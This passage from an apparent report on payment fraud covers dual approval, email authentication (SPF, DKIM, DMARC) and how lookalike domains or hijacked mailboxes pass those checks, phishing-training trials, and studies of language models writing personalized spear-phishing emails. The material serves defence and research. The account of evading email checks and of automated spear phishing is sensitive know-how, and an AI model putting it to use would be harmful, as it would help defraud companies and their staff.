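A fourth approver with the same understanding of the software would probably have approved the payment too. But someone who compared the amount leaving the bank with the interest due could have caught the mistake without knowing anything about the settings.

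### What hospitals have learned from double-checking

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites one comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. That is a 29% reduction, or about one fewer error for every 1,160 medications. The researchers who made the comparison questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically.

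A hospital in Victoria, Australia, let one nurse check medications that had previously required two, including some insulin doses and high-dose potassium chloride. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports four administration errors during seven months of single-checking, compared with five in the same units during the same months of the previous year. These numbers are too small to show that the second nurse made no difference. They also come from incident reports, which omit errors that nobody noticed.

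*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. In most of the comparative studies, researchers hadn't defined or investigated how well nurses followed independent double-checking. If a study finds no benefit, the reason may be that second checks don't catch errors or that nurses didn't carry them out properly.

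Some evidence suggests the latter. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians prepared drugs in a room with planted errors. They performed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% carried out any of the other items.

Even a completed form may be poor evidence of how well a payment was checked. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, distinguishes independent verification from "primed" confirmation, where the first nurse's answer can influence the second. A controller who opens a payment already marked as approved is in a similar position to the second nurse. The review also found that interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the risk is low discourage nurses from double-checking. The same could plausibly happen in an accounts department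 at the end of the month.

The oncology article also raises the concern that double-checking diffuses responsibility, so each person may take less care because someone else is also looking. In the formula, this raises *p* itself, which can make two approvers worse than one. Suppose a single approver would miss 20% of frauds, but each of two approvers relaxes and misses 40%. With a correlation of 0.5, 28% of frauds get past both. There is no good evidence that payment approvers relax this much.

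The hospital studies apply most directly to honest mistakes, such as a wrong amount. They probably overstate how well a second person catches deception. When a nurse compares a drug's label with the prescription, nobody has arranged for the two to agree, whereas a thief tries to make the email, letterhead and invoice agree and chooses a story meant to convince everyone who reads it. The studies also can't show how well dual authorization stops payments made with a stolen login, because that protection depends on the thief not having the second person's password, rather than on anyone's attention.

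### Giving the second approver something different to check

A company can lower the correlation by giving the second approver information that the first didn't rely on. For the dairy's controller, a note showing that the assistant had called a phone number taken from the email would have been enough.

The two approvers could also look for different problems. If the clerk concentrates on quantities and prices and the controller on recent changes to bank accounts, they may miss different frauds, making the correlation negative. If each still misses 20% of frauds and the correlation is −0.1, both miss only 2.4%, compared with 4% if their mistakes are independent. This works only if each remains reasonably good at catching every kind of fraud. A controller who ignores prices completely will have a higher *p*, which could cancel the benefit.

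Medidata avoided a second loss because its vice president and his colleague asked the president separately. A company could require the second approver to make the same check for every payment above a certain amount to a new payee, so that the check doesn't depend on somebody noticing an odd address.

Software that rejects signatures from unqualified people would have stopped the employee in the SEC's report who told subordinates to sign, but it can't detect whether a qualified approver has read anything before clicking.

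Companies with only two or three people in the office may find these controls difficult. They can still require two logins for new payees and large wires, while letting one person send small payments to established suppliers' accounts already on file. The second approver can log in later the same day, from a separate computer so that one virus can't capture both passwords.

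## What protocol analysis and measurement show about authenticating email senders

Sender authentication can stop some fraudulent requests before they reach the company, and so before a second approver would see them. The receiving mail server checks whether the sending server may use the domain that the email claims. The three checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, work well together against a thief who puts a company's exact domain in the sender field. They do little against other kinds of impersonation, and an email from a domain the thief registered can pass all three.

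### Two sender addresses in one email

Every email carries two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address to pass the message along, while the reader normally sees only the address in the "From" field. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) describes spoofing as falsifying this visible address so that the email seems to come from someone the reader trusts. The two addresses can also differ for legitimate reasons, for example when a company hires a service to send its invoices.

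The "From" field can also hold a display name, such as "Osgood Plastics". The sender can type anything there, and some mail programs show only the name, not the address, as Veit, Mossano and colleagues (2026) note in *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails*. A clerk using such a program may never see which domain an email came from.

### A genuine invoice passes the three checks

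On March 4, Osgood emailed its invoice to Tarn Valley Dairy. Suppose Osgood's domain is osgoodplastics.example and its mail server has the internet address 192.0.2.10. Osgood has published three records in the domain name system (DNS), the public directory that computers use to look up domains.

| Check | Where Osgood publishes the record | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | `osgoodplastics.example` | `v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all` |
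| DKIM | `mail1._domainkey.osgoodplastics.example` | `v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=` and a public key |
| DMARC | `_dmarc.osgoodplastics.example` | `v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@osgoodplastics.example` |

**SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether the domain's owner has listed the sending server. The dairy's mail server takes the domain from the envelope address, looks up its SPF record and finds 192.0.2.10, the IP address of the server delivering the invoice. The "-all" at the end of the record means that no other server may send for the domain. The invoice passes, but SPF doesn't check the address the clerk will see.

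**DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a digital signature. Osgood's server signed the text and some of the headers with a private key, and added the name of the signing domain. The dairy's server fetches the matching public key from DNS and verifies the signature, so DKIM passes too. A pass shows that the signed parts haven't changed since someone with Osgood's key signed them. If the signature were missing, the dairy's server couldn't tell whether the message was forged or came from a company that doesn't use DKIM.

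Neither check verifies the sender address that the recipient sees. *Forward Pass* (2023), a study of email forwarding, points out that DKIM doesn't compare the signing domain with the domain in that address, so an attacker can validly sign a forged email with a key for their own domain.

**DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) adds this comparison. A domain "aligns" if it matches the domain in the visible address. The rule is:

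DMARC passes = (SPF passes **and** the SPF domain aligns) **or** (DKIM passes **and** the DKIM domain aligns)

Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical, while relaxed alignment only requires them to belong to the same organization's domain. Under relaxed alignment, billing.osgoodplastics.example would therefore match osgoodplastics.example. Osgood's invoice has two aligned passes, though only one is required.

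If an email fails DMARC, the receiving server checks the policy in the DMARC record, marked "p=". The domain's owner can choose "none" to request no action, "quarantine" to ask receivers to treat the email as suspicious, usually by putting it in the spam folder, or "reject" to ask them to refuse it before delivery. The "rua" entry gives an address for reports, which can alert Osgood to forgeries and to mistakes in its own setup.

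### A forged address and a lookalike address

The next table compares the invoice with two emails from a thief. In the first, he writes Osgood's real address in the "From" field. In the second, he uses his own domain, which differs from Osgood's by a hyphen.

| | Osgood's invoice | Forged real address | Address with a hyphen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible domain | osgoodplastics.example | osgoodplastics.example | osgood-plastics.example |
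| SPF | Pass | Pass for the thief's own domain | Pass |
| DKIM | Pass | Pass for the thief's own domain | Pass |
| Alignment | Yes | No | Yes |
| DMARC | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Policy applied | None needed | Osgood's request to reject | None needed |

The last column describes the email the purchasing assistant received on March 17. Osgood's policy can't affect that email because it never uses Osgood's domain. The thief owns the hyphenated domain, so he can publish correct records for it.

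Abnormal AI's *2026 Attack Landscape Report* (2026), from an email security vendor, describes an email that an employee received in November 2025, written in German under the name of their company's managing director. It asked for a list of unpaid supplier invoices, with amounts and planned payment dates, from which a thief would learn which suppliers to imitate and when. The email came from an unrelated domain that the attacker controlled. It passed both SPF and DMARC, and Microsoft's filters let it into the inbox.

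Herr and Levine (2026) write in the standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, that DMARC can directly combat only "specific forms of exact-domain spoofing", which excludes lookalike domains and false display names. A pass means that the domain's owner authorized the use of the domain, not that the owner or the message is honest.

### Impersonation methods and the checks

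Most of the methods in this table appear in the cases of failed payments. The table assumes that the impersonated company has a reject policy and that the receiving server follows it.

| Method | SPF | DKIM | DMARC | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-domain spoofing | Can pass for another domain | Can pass for another domain | Fails | The president's address at Medidata |
| Lookalike domain | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass | petrofacltd.com in the Apache fraud |
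| False display name | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass | The managing director's name in the German email |
| Hijacked mailbox | Passes | Passes | Passes | The emails from Mobius's own account |
| Different reply address | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared | The "Reply To" field at Medidata |

Only exact-domain spoofing makes DMARC fail. A different reply address can be combined with any of the other methods, so the DMARC result depends on the visible sender. The email to Medidata's staff displayed the president's real address, and a reject policy on Medidata's own domain would probably stop the same email today. If the thief had combined the false reply address with a lookalike domain, the email would have passed DMARC.

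A hijacked mailbox passes because the checks authenticate domains, not people.

The protection also requires Osgood to publish a policy and the dairy's mail provider to apply it. Publishing a record for the dairy's own domain wouldn't protect it from forged Osgood emails, though it would help against emails forged in the name of the dairy's chief executive. DMARC is therefore easier to use against executive impersonation than against supplier impersonation, since a company controls its own domain and can choose how its own mail server handles a failure.

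### Why genuine email sometimes fails

Receivers have reason to hesitate over a reject policy because honest mail can also fail DMARC. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017), an early account of the problem, explains how. Suppose Osgood sends an invoice to an old dairy address that forwards everything to a new one. The forwarding server isn't on Osgood's list, so SPF fails. If the forwarder leaves the message unchanged, DKIM can still pass, and so can DMARC. A mailing list causes more trouble because it resends the message from its own server and often alters the text, for example by adding a footer. The alteration breaks the DKIM signature, so a genuine email may fail DMARC.

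EmailLabs notes that the 2026 revision of the standard didn't solve this. According to Egressif's guide, the revision tells receivers not to refuse an email because of a reject policy alone, and discourages such policies for domains whose users post to mailing lists. A reject policy is therefore a strong request that the receiving server may weigh against other evidence. Abnormal AI says that many security systems treat an authentication failure on another company's domain as only a weak sign of fraud.

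Forged emails can also pass authentication. Osgood might use outside services for its invoices and newsletters and list their servers in its SPF record. Other customers of those services may send from the same servers, so Osgood depends on each service to stop one customer from using another's domain. Hamza and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in SPF that left about 79,000 domains and their subdomains open to spoofing, even after they took DMARC's alignment rules into account. They consider SPF unsuitable as the basis for email authentication but think replacing it would be infeasible, so they propose a different way to configure it alongside DKIM and DMARC.

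Some genuine services let users add their own text to automatic notifications, such as invitations to open a shared document. Veit and colleagues point out that a thief's words can therefore arrive in an email that the service really sent.

A policy may also be weaker than it appears, because a domain can have a reject policy while its subdomains have "none", so a thief can still use invented subdomains. Receivers can make mistakes too. If the dairy routes incoming mail through a filtering service, its mail provider sees the filter's server as the sender, and SPF will fail for genuine suppliers. Staff may respond by telling the provider to trust everything from the filter. That is safe only if the filter runs the checks itself and mail can't reach the provider by another route.

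### How many domains enforce a policy

DMARC records are public, so researchers can count them without reading anyone's mail. In these three counts, enforcement means a policy of quarantine or reject. Some of the percentages are calculated from the published figures.

| Source and date | Domains examined | Publish DMARC | Publishers that enforce | All domains that enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berezin, July 2026 | Top 1 million | 46% | 47% | 22% |
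| EasyDMARC, early 2026 | Top 1.8 million | 52% | 44% | 23% |
| DMARCguard, February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30% | 42% | 13% |

Fewer than half of the domains with a DMARC record enforce it, according to Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026), EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) and DMARCguard's *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026). Berezin uses a slightly stricter test, which counts a domain as enforcing DMARC only if its policy covers all failing mail.

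The share of domains that publish a record depends heavily on the sample. DMARCguard's *DMARC Enforcement Gap* (2026) cites a count by Red Sift, another email security company, that found records on only 14.9% of 73.3 million domains, many of which hardly anyone uses. Among domains that publish a record, popular ones are more likely to enforce a policy. Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026) reports that 83.4% of publishers among the 1,000 most popular domains do so, compared with 57.4% of those ranked between 90,000 and 100,000.

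A company that wants to know about its suppliers needs narrower samples, and their results vary widely. PowerDMARC (2026) found DMARC records on 95.8% of several hundred American organizations' domains, and a policy of "reject" on 49.0%. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organizations in March 2026 and found that 29% had no record and 31% had a policy of "none", so thieves could spoof the domains of 60%. In Chile, *The Coverage Gap* (2026) found faults in the email authentication of 84% of 915 operators that the state classes as vitally important. Common faults included broken DKIM records, SPF records that required too many lookups, and DMARC policies of "none".

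Most of these counts come from companies that sell help with email authentication and benefit from alarming results, but anyone can check the records. In an afternoon, the dairy could look up its suppliers' records and see whose exact addresses a thief could still forge, though not whether anyone had tried. The Internet Society likewise cautions that a DNS record doesn't prove that an organization was attacked or that its messages are safe.

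### What the bulk-sender rules changed

In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending 5,000 or more emails a day to either provider would have to use DMARC. According to Länge and colleagues, the rule took effect in February 2024 for Yahoo and June 2024 for Google, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. Bulk senders must set up SPF and DKIM and publish a valid DMARC record, or the providers may send their mail to spam or refuse it. A DMARC policy of "none" satisfies all three, although Microsoft recommends "reject".

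Many domain owners did only what the rules required. EasyDMARC found that the share of domains with a valid DMARC record rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in 2026. Berezin finds a jump in published records after the 2024 rules, but no lasting rise in enforcement. The most common record in his data is `v=DMARC1; p=none;`, which 58,064 domains publish. Another 32,682 publish it without the final semicolon. Together they are about a fifth of the domains with a DMARC record, and because the record contains no reporting address, their owners don't even learn about forgeries.

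Studies differ on the trend. Berezin found that the share of publishers with an enforcing policy fell by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days, whereas Länge and colleagues, who checked the 100,000 most popular domains daily for eight months, found domains moving to more effective settings. Both may be right, since thirty days is a short period and Länge's domains are more popular on average. Over a longer period, enforcement has clearly grown. Studies from before 2019 found DMARC on fewer than 5% of domains, and in 2021 almost three-quarters of the records had a policy of "none".

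The rules were also not written for small suppliers. Osgood sends perhaps a few dozen emails a day, far below the threshold, so it could have no DMARC record and its invoices would still comply. A rule based on volume suits mass phishing and spam better than payment fraud, where one email to the right clerk can succeed.

### The revised standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force published a new version of DMARC on May 20, 2026, with the protocol in RFC 9989 and reporting in RFCs 9990 and 9991. DMARC is now on the organization's standards track for the first time, as a Proposed Standard, which Red Sift (2026) describes as the first step on that track.

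*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) lists the main changes. Domain owners can now set a separate policy for subdomains that don't exist, which addresses the invented subdomains mentioned above. The revision drops a setting that applied a policy to only a percentage of failing emails. Länge and colleagues had advised against that setting because some forgeries would get through. Receivers also have a new method for working out which domains belong to the same organization.

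These changes should make DMARC more consistent, but they don't extend it to lookalike domains, display names or hijacked mailboxes. A successor to DKIM is still a draft.

### How often thieves forge an exact address

The benefit of further enforcement depends on how often thieves use exact-domain spoofing. The best recent figures suggest that it accounts for a minority of BEC, but no source gives its share directly.

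The email security company Fortra examined thousands of BEC attempts in the first quarter of 2026 for the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. It found that 72% came from free webmail services, mostly Gmail, and 28% from other domains (APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026)). A thief with his own Gmail account passes authentication checks as a legitimate Gmail user, whatever display name he chooses. Exact-domain spoofing of companies could account for at most 28% of these attempts, and probably much less, because that share also includes lookalike domains and hijacked mailboxes. TahawulTech reports another set of Fortra figures, with 66% from webmail and 34% from domains that criminals had registered, which would mean that none of those attempts spoofed a company's exact domain.

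These shares measure attempts, not losses. Nearly half of the attempts in Fortra's data for that quarter asked for gift cards, and only 19% asked for wire transfers. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million BEC attacks in one quarter, most of them generic messages that took little effort. A carefully prepared fraud against an accounts department may use different methods from the average attempt.

Abnormal AI examined more than 18,500 campaigns from the second half of 2025 in which attackers posed as suppliers. It classed 87.5% as impersonation and 8.95% as coming from a supplier's hijacked account. The impersonation category combines lookalike addresses with spoofed ones, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many campaigns a reject policy would have stopped.

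Hijacked accounts sent only 0.95% of the false invoices but 26.5% of the requests to change a supplier's bank account. By calculation, these requests made up less than a quarter of all campaigns but about 70% of those from hijacked accounts. Abnormal AI suggests that thieves hijack an account when they expect the request to face scrutiny. Alternatively, thieves who already have a supplier's mailbox may find a change of bank account the most profitable way to use it. Either way, the checks are least useful against the request that can redirect every later payment.

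Attackers also hijack accounts inside the company they are targeting. Abnormal AI found that 13% of all BEC came from employees' own accounts after they were hijacked. The share ranged from 0.24% at organizations with up to 1,000 mailboxes to 23.2% at those with more than 50,000.

The share of exact-domain spoofing may be low partly because DMARC works. A security company that examines delivered or reported emails may never see the forgeries that other servers refused. Thieves may also prefer lookalike domains and webmail accounts partly because DMARC has made exact forgeries less reliable, in which case spoofing would return if companies stopped enforcing their policies. Measuring DMARC's effect would require counting refused emails and separating forgeries from legitimate emails that failed DMARC checks.

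A high pass rate is even less informative. DMARCguard cites a Cloudflare figure that 88.99% of messages passed DMARC in early 2026, but this would include emails that thieves sent from their own domains.

A DMARC pass is more useful if the dairy compares the authenticated domain with the one in Osgood's supplier record. DMARC would establish that the March 17 email came from osgood-plastics.example, and the record would show that Osgood uses a different domain. Software can make this comparison for every email, including those a language-model agent reads, and can catch a difference as small as a hyphen. The dairy still needs a callback, because the thief may have changed the domain on file or be writing from Osgood's own mailbox.

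## What field experiments show about training employees

Once a fraudulent email reaches an inbox, the company depends on the recipient to spot it, so many companies send their employees fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to those who click. In two large randomized trials, this training changed the share of emails that employees fell for by only one or two percentage points, lowering it in one trial and raising it in the other. Neither trial tested how accounts clerks handle requests to change a supplier's bank details.

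### How a phishing trial works

A company's security staff send an email that imitates phishing, such as a notice about a suspended account with a link to a login page. Software records who clicks and sometimes who enters a password. In "embedded" training, an employee who clicks lands on a page that explains the trick. A randomized trial also randomly assigns some employees to a control group that gets the same emails but no lesson.

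The control group matters because some phishing emails get far more clicks than others. At one American health system, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, and 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see its click rate fall by 94%, even if nobody had learned anything.

Comparing employees who saw the lesson with those who didn't is also misleading, because only people who click see it. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analyzed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Those who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. The researchers conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people, but they estimate that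 a click and its lesson together raise the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked got a lesson, so the study can't show what they would have done without one.

### Eight months at a health system

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) compared training with a control group among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The health system randomly divided them into five groups of about 3,950, and each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups got either a page to read or an exercise with questions, either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

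The table gives click rates for four of the ten emails. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published rates.

| Subject of the email | No training | The four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.76% | 12.04% |

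Training lowered the click rate on phishing emails by 1.7 percentage points on average. The effect was statistically significant but much smaller than the difference in click rate between weak and strong phishing emails. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

The average understates what a lesson might do for someone who reads it, because more than 40% of employees in the training groups never clicked and so never saw one. But over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. Among employees assigned the interactive exercise, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who hadn't, though they may have been more careful already. Ho and colleagues think the exercise probably taught them something, since employees who finished the reading page did no better than those who didn't.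 However, answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to a button, so people who finished the exercise may differ from people who finished the page.

The health system also required a yearly security course. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. This suggests the course has no benefit that wears off over the year. The comparison can't rule out a lasting benefit, though, because there was no group that had never taken the course.

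### Fifteen months at a large company

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that training made employees slightly more likely to fall for phishing. The partner company employed more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, it sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for an email by entering a password or enabling macros (small programs) in an attached document.

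The training group fell for 2,730 emails and the control group for 2,155, which works out to about 4.6% and 3.7% of the emails each group received. The training page may have given employees false confidence. In a questionnaire that only 151 people completed, 43% of those who remembered seeing the page said it had made them feel safe. Nobody had to read the page, so the result doesn't show that compulsory training would fail.

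The company also tested warnings above the emails. Employees fell for 2,994 emails with no warning, 998 with a short, one-sentence warning, and 893 with a detailed one, so the short warning cut failures by two-thirds. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use. The company put warnings on every fake email in these groups but not on genuine emails that looked suspicious, so employees could have learned that a warning meant a test. A filter can also add warnings only to emails it identifies as suspicious, and the message from Mobius's own mailbox would have had few signs of fraud for it to detect.

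### What a report button can catch

Lain and colleagues found more encouraging results on reporting. The company added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages, and employees kept using it throughout the 15 months. About 10% of the reports on fake emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. In the last five months, employees also made 918 reports of real phishing. By searching for similar messages, the researchers linked these reports to 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails in total. Automatic checks handled most reports, leaving about 1.5 a day for the IT department.

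This works well because one alert recipient can expose a mass campaign. Employees who used computers for varied office work, including accounting, reported 22% of the fake emails they received. If each recipient reports independently at that rate, the chance of at least one report is 92% with ten recipients, compared with 22% with one. Tarn Valley Dairy had more than two weeks between the false request and the payment, so even a slow report would have helped. But only the purchasing assistant had seen the email.

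### The case for training

Most earlier research found that training helps. Ho and colleagues describe studies at real organizations in which employees fell for fewer fake emails over time, but without a control group the researchers couldn't tell whether employees had learned or the later emails were less convincing. Laboratory studies were mostly positive too, but the volunteers in them pay attention to the training, and in one study that Ho and colleagues cite, they spent 15 minutes on it.

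Defenders of training can also say that these trials tested poor lessons. Hydari and colleagues found that pages with an emotional message or a clear request to report could largely eliminate the rise in clicking, while pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse. These comparisons were not randomized. In Dawkins and Haney's *Beyond the Click*, three experts discuss why many programs fail to change behavior and the need for better measures of success. Ho and colleagues measured clicks but not reports, so they would have missed any improvement in reporting.

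Another possibility is that simulations work as reminders. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study led by Lain, attributes the benefit to the periodic reminder of the threat rather than to the lesson, which employees rarely read. According to Ho and colleagues, employees in that study who got only an email warning of consequences for future failures did as well as those who got training. If so, phishing would be mainly a problem of attention, and a short reminder would be a cheaper remedy than a course.

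A small improvement can still be worthwhile. At the health system's rates, training would prevent about 1,700 clicks for every 100,000 phishing emails. But training does much less to keep out a thief who needs only one password. If the thief emails 20 employees and their mistakes are independent, training lowers the chance that at least one clicks from 95% to 92%.

### Lures written by language models

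The employees in both trials received emails based on standard templates. A language model can now write a different email for each person, using whatever it finds about them online.

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, wrote a profile and composed a spear phishing email, which is a phishing email aimed at a particular person. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The participants expected targeted marketing emails. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails written by experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person could edit. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate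 Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same rates.

With about 25 people in each group, a rate of 54% has a margin of error of nearly 20 points. The difference from generic phishing is too large to be chance, but the study can't establish that the tool was as good as the experts. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the tool wrote one for each person. Only 60 participants showed any activity, so some of the rest may never have opened their email.

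In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Their software started with only an email address and read the first five search results.

| Kind of email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.9% |
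| Personalized by software | 54% | 10.0% |
| Written for the target or group by people | 54% | 24.2% |

The click rates are much lower in the larger study, perhaps because its recipients hadn't signed up to receive emails. Personalization by software still more than doubled the rate, at a cost of about three cents an email. People were much better than software at personalizing emails, but Czybik and colleagues ran freely available models on their own computers and did little to optimize them, so a determined attacker could probably get better results from software. They also found that generic emails worked about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, which suggests that the danger comes mainly from cheap research on each target.

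Personalization may also weaken reporting. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey about machine-written emails, people who didn't intend to click were less likely to say they would report an email rather than delete it when it was more personal. Details that didn't fit the recipient's job raised suspicion. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found machine-written emails less suspicious when they seemed more personal. Both studies recorded what people said, not what they did at work. If the pattern holds at work, companies will get fewer reports, and each report will be less useful for identifying other phishing emails because every email is different.

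Czybik and colleagues recommend adding personalized attacks to training, but they didn't test whether this helps. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study, also advises companies to assume that some accounts will be compromised and plan for it.

### A click is not a payment

Even a stolen password is several steps away from a payment. The health system's trial counted only clicks. In the campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, 12.5% of the fake emails led to a click. In the campaigns that also measured password entry, only 3.0% led someone to enter a password. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, 73% of recorded clicks led to a dangerous action. That share is too high because the company counted a click on an attachment only if the employee also enabled macros. It also didn't check whether the passwords were real.

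*An application of cyberpsychology in business email compromise* (2020) describes a fraud at the company Unatrac. In April 2018, the chief financial officer entered their password on a fake Microsoft page. The thief used the account to send false invoices to the finance department, which made 15 payments totaling $11 million. A phishing test could have measured the officer's mistake, but the employees who made the payments didn't need to click on anything, because they believed a request from a colleague's real account.

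Many payment frauds involve no link, so an employee trained to hover over links and inspect login pages would have nothing to inspect. The false request at the dairy contained no link, and the first email to Pathé's director only asked a question. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023) notes that some attackers exchange several emails to build a relationship with the victim.

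Click rates could understate or overstate the risk of a false payment. Nurses and drivers rarely handle invoices, while an accounts clerk sees them every day and may notice an odd one. But the clerk also expects payment requests, so a false one can look routine.

No published field experiment seems to have sent employees false payment orders or changes of bank details and counted how many they acted on. In the study by Lain and colleagues, the partner company had planned a ninth email, a simulated CEO fraud, but canceled it after it caused confusion. Researchers would also need about 430 suitable employees in each group to detect a fall in failures from 10% to 5% with reasonable confidence. The dairy has only one purchasing assistant, so such a trial would need many companies.

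### Training people to follow a rule

Companies have good reason not to rely on employees to recognize a lie. Ho and colleagues suggest that technical measures may be a better investment, such as physical security keys for logging in and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. These can stop a thief from taking over a mailbox with a fake login page, as happened at Osgood, but not from writing to the dairy from a lookalike address.

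A callback rule protects payments in a similar way, because it doesn't depend on the purchasing assistant noticing the hyphen in the address. But people can skip or misapply the rule, as Apache's staff may have done.

Training could still help with this. The dairy could have the assistant practice making callbacks, which seems more likely to prevent the fraud than teaching her to spot suspicious emails. But the phishing trials provide no evidence that employees would keep making the calls when they are busy.

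## What payment-system data show about name checks, holds and recovery

If the purchasing assistant skips the callback, banks can still stop the fraud by comparing the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, delaying a suspicious payment, or freezing the money after it arrives. According to FBI figures, freezing can save much of the money in the cases the bureau takes up. The evidence on name checks is weaker because no published study seems to separate their effect from that of other changes. Many company payments also still go out without a name check.

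### Why a transfer is hard to reverse

Once the mule's bank accepted the dairy's $48,000, the dairy's bank could no longer cancel the payment by itself. It could only send a recall, which asks the other bank to return the money. The FBI advises victims to request a recall immediately, along with an indemnity, a promise by the victim's side to cover the receiving bank's losses if the return turns out to be a mistake. Recall policies vary by bank, and the receiving bank can freeze only what is still in the account.

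Fast payments can make stolen money harder to recover. Britain's Faster Payments System moves money between banks in near real time. In the euro payments area, instant transfers made up about 31% of all credit transfers by October 2025, according to the ECB's *Status update on SCT Inst scheme QR code standardisation and VoP scheme*. A thief can therefore pass the money to a second mule soon after it arrives. Each further account adds another bank that has to agree to a freeze, and sometimes another country.

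The mule may be no help either. In the FBI's Missouri case, the property buyer's money went to an account whose holder was the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

### Why the mule's bank could ignore the name

The dairy's payment order named Osgood Plastics but gave the number of the mule's account. Section 4A-207 of the US Uniform Commercial Code generally lets the receiving bank rely on the number if it doesn't know that the name and number identify different people. Minnesota has enacted this rule in its statutes as *Misdescription of Beneficiary*.

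A bank loses its protection only if it actually knows that the account name and number don't match, so a bank that carelessly misses the mismatch is still protected (LexisNexis, 2019). The rule is meant to promote automation. A computer can match an account number exactly, but a person has to decide whether "Osgood Plastics" and "Osgood Plastics Holdings Inc." are the same company.

The rule also gives the bank little reason to compare names, since it may lose its protection if it knows of a mismatch and pays anyway. The dairy would therefore have a weak claim against the mule's bank unless it could show that the bank knew of the mismatch.

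Nacha's new fraud monitoring rules for ACH payments took effect in stages during 2026. They require banks, and companies that send ACH payments, to have risk-based procedures for identifying fraudulent payments, including those that a deceived employee authorized. Receiving banks have to monitor incoming payments too. But the rules don't require a check of the payee's name or a fixed delay, so their effect will depend on what each bank decides to look for.

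### A payee name check, step by step

Banks in the eurozone have had to offer a name check, Verification of Payee, since October 9, 2025. Suppose Tarn Valley and Osgood were both there. The check, which Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes, would go like this:

1. The clerk enters the name "Osgood Plastics" and the account number from the thief's email.
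2. The dairy's bank sends both to the bank that holds the account.
3. That bank compares the name with its own records and returns one of four results.
4. The dairy's bank shows the clerk the result, and she decides whether to authorize the payment.

| Result | What the clerk learns | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name and number belong together | |
| Close match | The names are similar, and she sees the registered one | A typing error or an abbreviation |
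| No match | The names differ | The supplier trades under a brand name |
| Verification not possible | Nothing about the name | A technical fault, or a bank the system can't reach |

The bank that holds the account is liable for its answer to a name check, according to the Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee*. That liability gives the bank a reason to compare names carefully, which banks don't have under the American rule. Finance Finland's *Online credit transfers will change on 9 October* warns that a payer who continues despite a mismatch accepts full responsibility for the payment.

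The British name check, Confirmation of Payee, is older than the European scheme and covers more than 99% of UK payments, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *International Fraud Awareness Week*. The European scheme had more than 2,700 participating banks and payment firms within six months, according to the European Payments Council's *2025* (2026).

### Which frauds a name check catches

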